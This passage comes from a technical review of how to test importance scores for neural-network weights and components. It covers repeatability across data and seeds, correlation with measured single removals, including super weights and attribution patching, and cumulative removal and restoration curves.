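Deng and colleagues repeated this test with networks trained from five different seeds, using the same random halves each time, to measure noise in the scores. They also kept the training seed fixed and drew five new sets of halves to measure noise in the ground truth. The error bars were small in both cases, except for methods whose correlation was close to zero. The researchers computed the scores from one pool of 50 networks and the ground truth from another 50, so a peculiarity of one network couldn't influence both.

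For parameters, the experimenter would first recompute the score on several batches while keeping the measured effects fixed, then remeasure the effects on several test sets while keeping the score fixed. Setting a weight to zero involves no randomness, so the noise in its measured effect comes mainly from the choice of test examples. If the correlation between scores and effects varies mostly with the scoring batch, the score should be computed on more data, and if it varies mostly with the test set, the effects should be measured on more test examples.

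### Repeated rankings of connections

Three studies from 2026 measured repeatability in language models. All three concern connections between components, so their figures don't carry over directly to weights.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a sentence with a later year than one it mentions. In GPT-2 small, the paper also measured the exact effect of replacing the signal on each connection, one example at a time. The standard deviation of this effect across examples was often close to half its mean. When the effect was estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean.

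An average can be reliable even when individual examples vary widely. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent examples has a standard error of about 10 per cent. The ranking becomes unstable when this error exceeds the gaps between neighbouring scores, which easily happens when thousands of connections have similar scores near the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap datasets and selected a circuit from each. The mean Jaccard index between circuits, across models and tasks, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their connections. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. The mean index was higher for new datasets from the same broader distribution (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). The authors infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts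 than the individual connections are to sampling noise. But the higher figures are puzzling, because new datasets bring sampling noise too, and bootstrap datasets should agree more than fresh ones.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The index expected by chance rises with the size of the circuit, so a circuit that contains half the network can reach 0.8 much more easily than one that contains a hundredth of it.

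Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared a standard method, EAP-IG, with their own, CEAP, on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. They drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, selected a circuit from each set, and computed the six pairwise Jaccard indices. Both methods multiply gradients by changes in a connection's signal along a path from one input to another. EAP-IG divides the total change equally among the steps, while CEAP uses the actual change at each step.

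Suppose a signal rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 10. The output changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG uses a change of 0.5 for each step, so its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. It would therefore rank this connection above one whose true effect is 3.

CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's, and sometimes more. A method could get high overlap by choosing the same irrelevant connections every time, so Wu and colleagues also checked how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. The two methods did about equally well.

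Even two very large batches can give different rankings if they mix sentence templates in different proportions. When Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each sentence separately, the circuits depended on the sentence's template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits inside a group and almost none between groups. Scoring each template separately shows whether the template mix caused a disagreement.

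Low overlap also doesn't prove that either selection is wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. They used ACDC, which selects connections without ranking them. It removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. They ran it on five Pythia models under five conditions, four with words from different frequency bands and one with a mixture. Three fresh samples per condition for each model gave 75 circuits.

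| | Smallest model (70M) | Largest model (1.4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of connections kept | 31% | 2.8% |
| Jaccard index expected by chance | 0.18 | 0.014 |
| Mean index between repeats of one frequency band | 0.795 | 0.385 |
| Connections found in all three repeats | 68–73% | 21–27% |

Despite these differences, the circuits worked about as well on another repeat's test data as on their own. The ratio of the two accuracies ranged from 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two connections can do the same job, the method can remove either but must keep the other, and a small difference between samples determines which one stays.

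In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had a mean index of 0.366, and repeats within the same band reached only 0.385. The low index across bands therefore does not show that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

When connections are interchangeable, a ranking computed on a fresh sample would have selected different ones. This seriously undermines the claim that these particular connections carry out the behaviour, but it matters little for compressing a network, which requires only one working selection.

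### Repeated scores for weights

There is less evidence about individual weights. Studies of language-model pruning often repeat the whole procedure with new calibration data (the data used to compute the scores) and report how well the pruned networks perform. *ACE* (2025) does this for Wanda, a score that multiplies a weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input. Pruning LLaMA-7B three times, each with a different calibration sample, gave perplexities of 7.89, 8.19 and 7.76 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) uses eight random samples from each of 15 text sources, or 120 runs for every combination of model and pruning method, and also reports the spread in retained performance. Neither result shows how much the rankings changed, because networks with different weights removed can perform equally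 well.

*PALS* (2026) does not formally test how repeatable its scores are and leaves a calibration bootstrap to future work. It argues that the scores should be stable because each layer's statistics come from about 262,000 word positions. But those positions come from only 128 samples of text, so they contain far less information than 262,000 independent positions would.

*CoCurve* tests how repeatable importance scores are for groups of weights. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it recomputes the scores on random halves of the calibration data. The Pearson correlation between halves is 0.994 to 1.000 for the scores of individual groups and 0.885 to 0.996 for the scores of interactions between two groups. A few very large values can push a Pearson correlation close to 1 even when the order of the other scores changes. The figures also don't show how repeatable the scores of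 single weights are, because adding up scores within a group can average out their errors.

Near convergence, the signed first-order score is likely to rank parameters differently from batch to batch, because average gradients are close to zero. If the gradients on single examples vary with a standard deviation of 3, their average over 100 examples has an error of about 0.3. A true average of 0.03 would be only a tenth of that error, so the ranking would be mostly noise. Squaring before averaging usually makes the ranking more stable, but it changes what the score estimates.

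### Seeds

The next test is to train the network again with another seed. Comparing the two rankings weight by weight doesn't work, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units that apply the same function h. The first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has 1 and 5, so the output is 2·h(3x) + 5·h(x). Swapping the units, along with all their weights, gives 5·h(x) + 2·h(3x), which is the same function. But the first incoming weight is now 1 instead of 3.

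A layer with 100 units can have them reordered in about 10^158 ways without changing the function it computes, and nothing makes two separately initialised runs end up with the same order. The attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way. Two networks could therefore compute exactly the same function, with the same importance scores apart from the order of the units, and still show almost no correlation between scores at the same index. Deng and colleagues could compare separately trained networks directly because they ranked training examples, which can be matched across seeds.

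One solution is to match the units first. The experimenter runs the same inputs through both networks, correlates each unit's activations with those of every unit in the corresponding layer of the other network, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The experimenter then reorders one network to fit the pairing and compares the scores. Some units may have no real counterpart, so a low correlation between scores could reflect poor matches instead of an unstable score. Reporting how well the units match helps distinguish the two.

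Some arbitrary differences remain after matching. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the magnitude ranking but not the network's function. The first-order score g·w stays the same because the gradient of a doubled weight is half as large.

A coarser option is to compare layers, which need no matching because they already correspond between runs of the same architecture. The experimenter can compute each layer's average score, or its share of the top 5 per cent of weights, and compare these profiles across seeds. However, a network with 12 layers gives only 12 points for the correlation, and agreement between profiles doesn't show that the same kinds of weights rank highest within a layer.

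The third option is to compare runs that start from the same weights, such as several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint with the data in different orders. An index then refers to a comparable parameter in each run, as long as the runs' weights stay close together. Runs that share only their random initial weights are less suitable, because they can drift far apart early in training. Comparing fine-tuning runs shows only how much the ranking depends on chance during fine-tuning.

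When a paper reports results from several seeds, readers need to check what the seed controlled. In the nine runs of *PALS*, the seed affected only how the method broke ties between equal scores. The network and the calibration data stayed the same, so the small spread in the results doesn't show how much they would change with a different network or different calibration data.

### Checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single run avoid the matching problem because each weight keeps its index throughout training. In an early study of this kind, *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) fine-tuned BERT for three epochs (passes through the training data) on each of five language tasks, at four learning rates, and compared each weight's position in the magnitude ranking before and after fine-tuning.

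Fine-tuning moved weights in the ranking by an average of 0.79 to 4.12 per cent of the list's length, compared with 33 per cent for a random shuffle. Weights moved further with larger datasets and higher learning rates, and the largest weights moved least. Pruning before fine-tuning removed nearly the same weights as pruning afterwards, with less than 6 per cent of the mask changing.

Networks pruned after fine-tuning were no more accurate than networks pruned before it, although Gordon and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to produce a ranking better suited to each task. This may be because all five tasks need the same weights, or because brief fine-tuning changes the weights too little for their magnitudes to show which ones a task needs. The stability of the ranking is consistent with both explanations.

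Gradient-based rankings can change more. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, scored attention heads and MLP channels (neurons) in Llama models, pruned the lowest-ranked ones, and recomputed the scores of those that remained. They used the same calibration data both times and compared rankings within each layer. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 after pruning 10 per cent, and at 0.69 to 0.77 after pruning 50 per cent. Rankings changed most in the middle and least at the top and bottom. This held for both a first-order score and one based on squared gradients.

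Part of that pattern would appear in almost any ranking, because an item in the top fifth can only move down, while an item in the middle can move either way. Comparing only the survivors also leaves out the lowest scores, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation. The drop to about 0.7 is therefore not entirely due to changes in what the remaining parts do, but it is still a reason not to use one ranking for a long series of removals.

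Comparisons between checkpoints also need a baseline from repeated batches. If rankings from two checkpoints correlate at 0.7 on separate data, and so do rankings from one checkpoint on two separate batches, the comparison gives no evidence that importance changed during training. Using the same batch for both checkpoints, as Salim and colleagues did for their original and pruned networks, removes much of the noise caused by differences between batches. But errors specific to that batch can then appear in both rankings and make them look more alike.

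A score can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because repeating a measurement reveals only errors that change from one repeat to the next. Magnitude uses no data, so it gives the same ranking on every batch, but so would sorting the weights alphabetically by name. The first-order score of the trained one-weight network is 0 on every batch with the same loss, even though the network needs the weight.

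## Correlating scores with measured single removals

Comparing scores with measured ablation effects can reveal errors that stay the same from one repeat to the next. Once the experimenter has specified the ablation, the comparison takes five steps:

1. Run the intact network on the test examples twice. Any difference between the two losses is numerical noise, and effects no larger than that count as ties.
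2. Draw a sample of parameters.
3. Set one of them to zero, run the same examples again and record the change in loss.
4. Put the original value back and check that the loss returns to its starting value.
5. Do the same for every other parameter in the sample, then correlate the recorded changes with the scores.

Without step 4, every measurement after the first would come from a network that was already damaged. The examples have to stay the same because some are much harder than others, and switching them could change the loss more than removing most single weights does. Signs also have to be handled the same way in scores and effects, so a squared score is compared with squared changes and a signed score with signed changes.

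### How many parameters to measure

A rank correlation computed from n parameters has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), or about 0.03 for 1,000 parameters and 0.19 for 30. With 30 parameters, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with true values from −0.07 to 0.60. Strong correlations have smaller errors, so an observed 0.9 is compatible with true values from about 0.80 to 0.95 with 30 parameters and 0.89 to 0.91 with 1,000.

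These figures assume that the sample contains the parameters of interest. If one weight in a thousand matters, a uniform sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average, and 37 per cent of such samples contain none. The correlation then mostly measures how well the scores rank weights that hardly matter.

The remedy is to divide the ranking into strata by score and sample each one separately. For a network of a million weights, the design might look like this:

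| Stratum, by score | Weights in it | Sampled | Each sampled weight stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| Next 0.9% | 9,000 | 250 | 36 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 250 | 360 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 250 | 3,600 |

The top tenth of the ranking makes up three quarters of this sample, so a plain correlation over the 1,000 weights would not describe the whole network. To correct for this, the experimenter counts each sampled weight as many times as the last column shows in every average used in the correlation. For a rank correlation, each weight's rank by score is already known, because every weight in the network has a score. The experimenter estimates its rank by effect by adding up the last column for all sampled weights with a larger effect.

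Reweighting makes the estimate for the whole network less precise. The effective sample size, commonly approximated as the square of the summed sampling weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 1,000 to about 306, and the standard error rises from 0.03 to about 0.06. In return, the experimenter gets 250 measurements from the network's top 1,000 weights, compared with one from a uniform sample.

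Stratifying by score is a good way to find weights that rank high but have no effect, but a poor way to find low-ranked weights that matter. If none of the 250 weights sampled from the bottom stratum has a large effect, up to 1.2 per cent of that stratum, or nearly 11,000 weights, could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence. It helps to also sample the top-ranked weights on a second, unrelated score, since a weight that ranks low on one score may rank high on another.

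### Super weights

In language models, importance can be concentrated in far fewer than one weight in a thousand. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They then kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the first. Accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent and perplexity rose to 6.08. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so removing the single weight raised the loss by 5.4, while removing the other 7,000 raised it by 0.07.

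Yu and colleagues call such parameters super weights. They found at most six in any model they examined, all in the down-projection, the matrix that produces an MLP block's output. To locate one, they run a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of that matrix contain an extreme value. The positions of the two extremes identify one weight. They remove it and repeat until the extremes are mostly gone.

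A uniform sample of 1,000 weights from Llama-7B would have about one chance in seven million of including the super weight. Even a random 250 of the 7,001 largest weights would include it less than 4 per cent of the time. When a few removals may have far larger effects than the rest, it's better to measure the whole top stratum. At one second per removal, measuring all 7,001 weights takes about two hours.

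Later work confirms the published cases but casts doubt on how general they are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. Removing the two largest weights from each of five other models had no measurable effect, although the largest weights in one of these models were bigger than OLMo-1B's, so magnitude alone doesn't identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues didn't search the second five models for extreme activations, so those models may still have super weights.

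The same study also tested fine-tuning only the highest-ranked parameters, and found that weights essential to a model can be poor ones to train. Training 4,096 super-weight candidates in OLMo-1B, with everything else frozen, cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it to 64.2 per cent, though in a single run.

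Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, looked for critical weights with the first-order score −g·w. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance on most of their tests close to zero. Removing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude alone or gradient alone did much less damage. But Datta and colleagues removed the weights together, so a few of the 1,500 could account for most of the collapse. Removing the weights with the most negative scores also made the model collapse, although by the first-order formula it should have lowered the loss, so only the size of the score was informative here.

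Other studies report the same concentration in units larger than single parameters. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models. In one with 72 billion parameters, silencing three of the 1.1 billion neurons counted in the paper raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* covers models that split each layer into many subnetworks, called experts, and send each word to only a few. It reports that a very small number of experts are crucial.

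In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the search for extreme activations to several models of this kind. Every model had candidate super weights, but zeroing them stopped only one model, Qwen3-MoE, from writing coherently. Some of the extreme values appeared with one demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 prompts. The test was small, with 570 exam questions, but it illustrates why an extreme activation is only a score, and why researchers still have to remove the weight to measure its effect.

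### Four measures on six weights

The choice of correlation measure matters most when a few effects are much larger than the rest. The table gives made-up scores and effects for six weights.

| Weight | Score | Measured effect | Position by score | Position by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
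| F | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Each weight's score deviation is its score minus the average score, and its effect deviation is its effect minus the average effect. The correlation is the sum over all weights of score deviation × effect deviation, divided by √(sum of squared score deviations × sum of squared effect deviations). Here the average score is 4, the average effect is 5, and the correlation is 88/√(40 × 280) = 0.83.

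When there are no ties, Spearman's rho, the correlation between positions, simplifies to 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a weight's two positions. The squared differences add up to 24, so rho is 1 − 144/210 = 0.31.

The six weights form 15 pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of 9 pairs and disagree on 6, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20.

The top-2 overlap is one half. The score selects A and B, while the largest effects belong to A and D.

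The Pearson correlation of 0.83 comes almost entirely from weight A. Without A, the Pearson and Spearman correlations for the remaining five weights are both −0.2. A score that picks out one super weight and orders the rest at random can therefore have a high Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation has the opposite weakness, since in a sample of 1,000 weights it would barely change if the score ranked the super weight fiftieth instead of first.

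This happens in real data too. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which are language models trained to rate answers, and compares two numbers for each of 64 components. In one case the Pearson correlation was 0.42 and apparently significant (p = 0.0005), while the Spearman correlation was 0.125 and not significant (p = 0.33). The paper attributes such disagreements to single extreme components. A plot of the scores against the effects reveals such cases at once, so the experimenter should make one before reporting any coefficient.

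### What a correlation of 0.9 implies about the top

Even without extreme values, scores that correlate highly with effects may identify the top parameters less reliably than one might expect. Suppose that scores and effects, each measured in standard deviations from its average, follow a bivariate normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.9. The top 1 per cent on either scale then starts at 2.33.

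Among weights with score x, the effects average 0.9x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. A weight with a score of 2.33, the cut-off for the top 1 per cent, has an expected effect of 2.09 and a 30 per cent chance of being in the true top 1 per cent. At a score of 3, the expected effect is 2.7 and the chance is 80 per cent. Most weights in the score's top 1 per cent lie close to the cut-off, so about 54 per cent of them are in the true top 1 per cent.

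Nearly half of the weights the score selects are therefore wrong choices, and it misses just as many of the right ones. The correlation would have to exceed 0.995 for the overlap to reach 90 per cent.

The same model helps in comparing figures from different papers, because the three coefficients have different scales. Under that model, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a Spearman's rho of 0.89 but a Kendall's tau of only 0.71, so a tau of 0.7 indicates much closer agreement than a rho of 0.7.

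Real effects rarely follow a bell curve, so the 54 per cent figure is only a warning and does not predict the result for any particular network. The experimenter can estimate that result directly from the stratified sample by using the reweighted sample to find the cutoff for the true top 1 per cent of effects, then counting how many sampled weights from the score's top 1 per cent exceed it.

### Agreement between layers and within them

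Two rankings of a network's weights can correlate strongly even if they agree only on the order of the layers. With L layers of equal size, the correlation is 1 − 1/L², which is 0.75 for two layers and 0.993 for 12. If the layers of a 12-layer network don't overlap in importance, a score could therefore reach 0.99 while containing no information about which weights within a layer matter.

Conversely, if a score orders the weights correctly inside every layer but has a larger scale in some layers than in others, the correlation over the whole network will be lower than the correlations within layers. Rescaling the score in each layer can fix this problem, but it can't correct a poor ordering within a layer.

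The best-known correlation study, published by Molchanov and colleagues in 2019, shows both effects. They scored filters in three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the oracle ranking, they set one filter at a time to zero and squared the resulting change in loss on a few thousand images. For their preferred score, they multiplied each filter's output by a gate fixed at 1 and squared the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. This is the square of the first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the gate were set to zero.

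The score's agreement with the oracle depended on the position of the gate. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard average and spread, then multiplies it by one learned number (the scale) and adds another. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the first-order score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the oracle when the gate came after this step and 0.30 when it came before. A likely reason is that normalisation cancels a small shrinkage of its input, so the derivative is close to zero, while setting the input to zero removes the signal completely. The formula was the same in both positions, so a published correlation for "the first-order score" means little unless the paper gives the gate's position.

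The table gives the Spearman correlations for the three large networks. In each cell, the first number is the average within layers and the second is for all layers together.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, gate after normalisation | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.93 |
| The same, squared for each image separately | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
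| First-order, on the filter's weights | 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| First-order, on the normalisation scale | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.43 |
| Size of the normalisation scale | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.30 |
| First-order, on layer outputs (the 2016 method) | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.47 |

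Molchanov and colleagues' headline figure, a correlation above 93 per cent in all three networks, comes from the second numbers in the first row. The averages within layers are 87, 97 and 85 per cent, which are still the best or second-best in their columns but show weaker agreement. The gap is clearest in VGG11-BN, where the 2016 method correlates at 0.97 across the network but only 0.58 within its layers. Four quite different scores all reach 0.97 or more across that network.

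Weight magnitude has the opposite pattern in DenseNet-201, where its correlation falls from 0.74 within layers to 0.30 across them. These results suggest that, in this network, magnitude ranks importance fairly well within a layer but poorly between layers. Molchanov and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that magnitude represents importance badly.

They also found Pearson correlations above 0.92 in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 and wrote that they could "almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". But a correlation of 0.925 leaves about 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, and a few large effects can dominate it, so the prediction for an ordinary filter may be much worse.

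The oracle for this table used training images. When Molchanov and colleagues measured the effects again on test images, the two oracle rankings agreed at 95.67 per cent. Entries in the table changed by 0.04 on average, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The measured effects of removing a filter were therefore mostly not specific to the training images. The study does not cover single weights or combinations of filters, the latter of which require a greedy or exhaustive oracle.

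### Why single removals favour gradient scores

A year earlier, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) had proposed conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units. The input follows the same straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture. At each step, the method multiplies the change in a unit's value by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that unit. The sum of these products is the unit's conductance. The conductances in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the baseline.

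To check the scores, Dhamdhere and colleagues silenced filters one at a time in an image network and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. They used 100 images and tested only the ten filters, out of 5,484, that each method ranked highest for each image. They ran a similar test on 100 inputs to a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the scores and the measured drops.

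| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (the unit's value) | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence (the average gradient along the path) | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient × activation beat conductance, the more complex score that Dhamdhere and colleagues had proposed. They warn that the comparison artificially favours gradient × activation, because silencing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient with a large step.

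Whether that is a defect of the test depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Gradient × activation is the first-order estimate of what happens when one unit's activation goes to zero and nothing else changes. If importance means exactly that, a correlation of 0.92 is a success. Conductance measures how much of the output passes through the unit as the input changes from a black image to the actual picture, so a single removal can't show whether a conductance score is right. The warning does matter for anyone who wants to use single removals to predict the effect of removing sets of units. A high correlation shows that the output responds almost linearly when one unit shrinks, but two units that back each other up can both have small gradients and small single effects even though removing both would do severe damage.

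The image figures of 0.79 and 0.92 are also harder to compare because each method supplied its own ten filters. The test also could not detect an important filter that a method had left out of its top ten.

### Tests on transformers

Both of those studies used image or text classifiers built from filters. Current language models are transformers, which are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and the comparable tests on them replace a component's activation instead of deleting its weights. Activation patching runs the model on one input, swaps in a component's activation from a second, slightly different input, and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change as g·δ, where g is the gradient and δ is the difference between the two activations. This is the same first-order score as before, but with the second input's activation as the replacement value.

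*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared scores with measured effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For attention heads, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. If scores and effects are jointly normal, these values correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.52 and 0.90. In GPT-2, on a task about comparing years, the scores identified 70 per cent of the five heads with the largest measured effects. One head known to take part in indirect object identification ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by score, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

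Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the curvature of the rest of the network. The patched unit's own curvature was 2 to 66 times smaller than that of the rest and almost unrelated to it. They therefore compute, through the whole network, the second-order term ½·δᵀHδ that the first-order estimate omits. They treat a high ratio of this term to the estimate as a warning that the estimate may be inaccurate. For the misplaced GPT-2 head, the ratio was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36 per cent of the flagged components were that far off.

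Adding the second-order term usually helped. In the year task, adding it in five small steps raised the overlap from 70 to 83 per cent. But on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, adding it in a single step raised the average error for the five most important components from 22 to 47 per cent of the range of true effects. Using five steps reduced the error to 18 per cent. The activations there were too far apart for a single Taylor expansion to be accurate, which is also a problem when a weight's trained value is far from zero.

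Normalisation seemed a likely cause of the error, given its effect in ResNet-18. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports testing attribution patching on a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without normalisation layers. The method was no more accurate there than in the original model, so the error must come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the model.

Good agreement in one transformer also doesn't guarantee good agreement in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested layers in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instruction, for instance by swapping left and right, and compared the estimated and measured effects on the predicted movement. The estimates closely followed the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The models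 differ in how they feed the instruction into the part that plans movements, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the estimates failed in π0.5.

Scores that don't use gradients can fail too. The attribution in *reward-lens* measures how much each component adds directly to the final rating. Over six comparisons, its Spearman correlation with the absolute effect of patching never exceeded 0.3, and the only two correlations distinguishable from zero were negative. Late MLP blocks contributed most to the rating, yet patching them changed almost nothing. Each comparison used a single pair of answers, so the exact values are uncertain.

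None of these transformer studies correlates a score with the measured effects of removing single weights. The super weight experiments remove single weights, but only a handful chosen for being extreme, and they don't compare a full ranking with the effects. Checking a ranking of weights in a language model therefore requires running the comparison on that model.

The measurements can also improve the ranking. Zhang and Wang describe Guided-AP, a method that learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements and then corrects the estimates for unmeasured components. The experimenter has to measure a second sample to check the corrected scores, because the first is no longer an independent test.

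## Removing and restoring parameters in ranked order

Pruning removes many weights at once, and a claim that certain weights carry out a behaviour usually concerns a whole set of them. Effects measured one weight at a time don't settle either case, because they may not add up. So the experimenter also removes parameters cumulatively, in ranked order, and plots performance against the number removed. The order of removal determines which claim the curve tests:

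- Removing the highest-ranked parameters first tests whether the network needs them. Under a good ranking, performance falls steeply from the start.
- Removing the lowest-ranked parameters first tests whether the network can do without them. Performance should stay level for as long as possible.
- Restoring the highest-ranked parameters first, into a network where all the ranked parameters are ablated, tests whether they suffice. Performance should return early.

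Removing the lowest-ranked 90 per cent of parameters leaves the same network as restoring the top 10 per cent. So if the replacement values match and nobody retrains the network along the way, the restoration curve is the lowest-first ablation curve read backwards. A ranking can do well on one part of this curve and badly on another, and which part matters depends on how the ranking is used. For pruning half of a network, it is the part where most parameters are still present. To test a claim that 1 per cent of the weights carry out a behaviour, researchers need the part where nearly all parameters are missing.

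### One network, two rankings

The highest-first curve contains different measurements from the other two and can contradict them. Suppose a network has six weights, A to F. It answers every question correctly if A and B are both present or C and D are both present, and otherwise it gets every question wrong. E and F do nothing. One ranking keeps the pairs together (A, B, E, F, C, D), and another splits them (A, C, E, F, B, D). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

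| Number of weights removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs together, highest removed first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs together, lowest removed first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs together, highest restored first | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs split, highest removed first | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
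| Pairs split, lowest removed first | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs split, highest restored first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The ranking that keeps pairs together passes the sufficiency test, because restoring only A and B brings back full performance. It also passes the dispensability test, because removing the four lowest-ranked weights does not reduce performance. But it fails the necessity test, because removing the four highest-ranked weights does not reduce performance either.

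The ranking that splits the pairs gives the opposite result. Removing its top two weights, A and C, breaks both pairs and destroys performance. But restoring its top four recovers no performance, and removing its bottom two does as much damage as removing its top two.

No ranking of these weights gives the best possible result on both tests. Removing weights in ranked order causes the fastest collapse only if the top two come from different pairs, while restoring them in ranked order gives the fastest recovery only if the top two form a pair. This is because each pair can compensate for the loss of the other, which also means that removing any one weight has no effect.

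*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists three related criteria that researchers use for circuits: faithfulness, minimality and completeness. A circuit is faithful if it alone performs about as well as the full model. It is minimal if all its parts are necessary, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. To check completeness, researchers ablate random parts of the circuit and compare how the circuit and the full model respond. In the six-weight network, the circuit of A and B is faithful and minimal but not complete, since removing A takes the circuit from 100 to 0 while leaving the full network at 100.

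### From a curve to a single number

To compare many rankings, researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it. A larger area indicates a better ranking for restoration curves and lowest-first ablation curves, while a smaller area does for highest-first ablation curves.

Suppose an experimenter restores parameters in the order given by each of two rankings, P and Q, and measures performance at four points. Performance is scaled so that the ablated network scores 0 and the intact network scores 1.

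| Share of parameters restored | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Performance under Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

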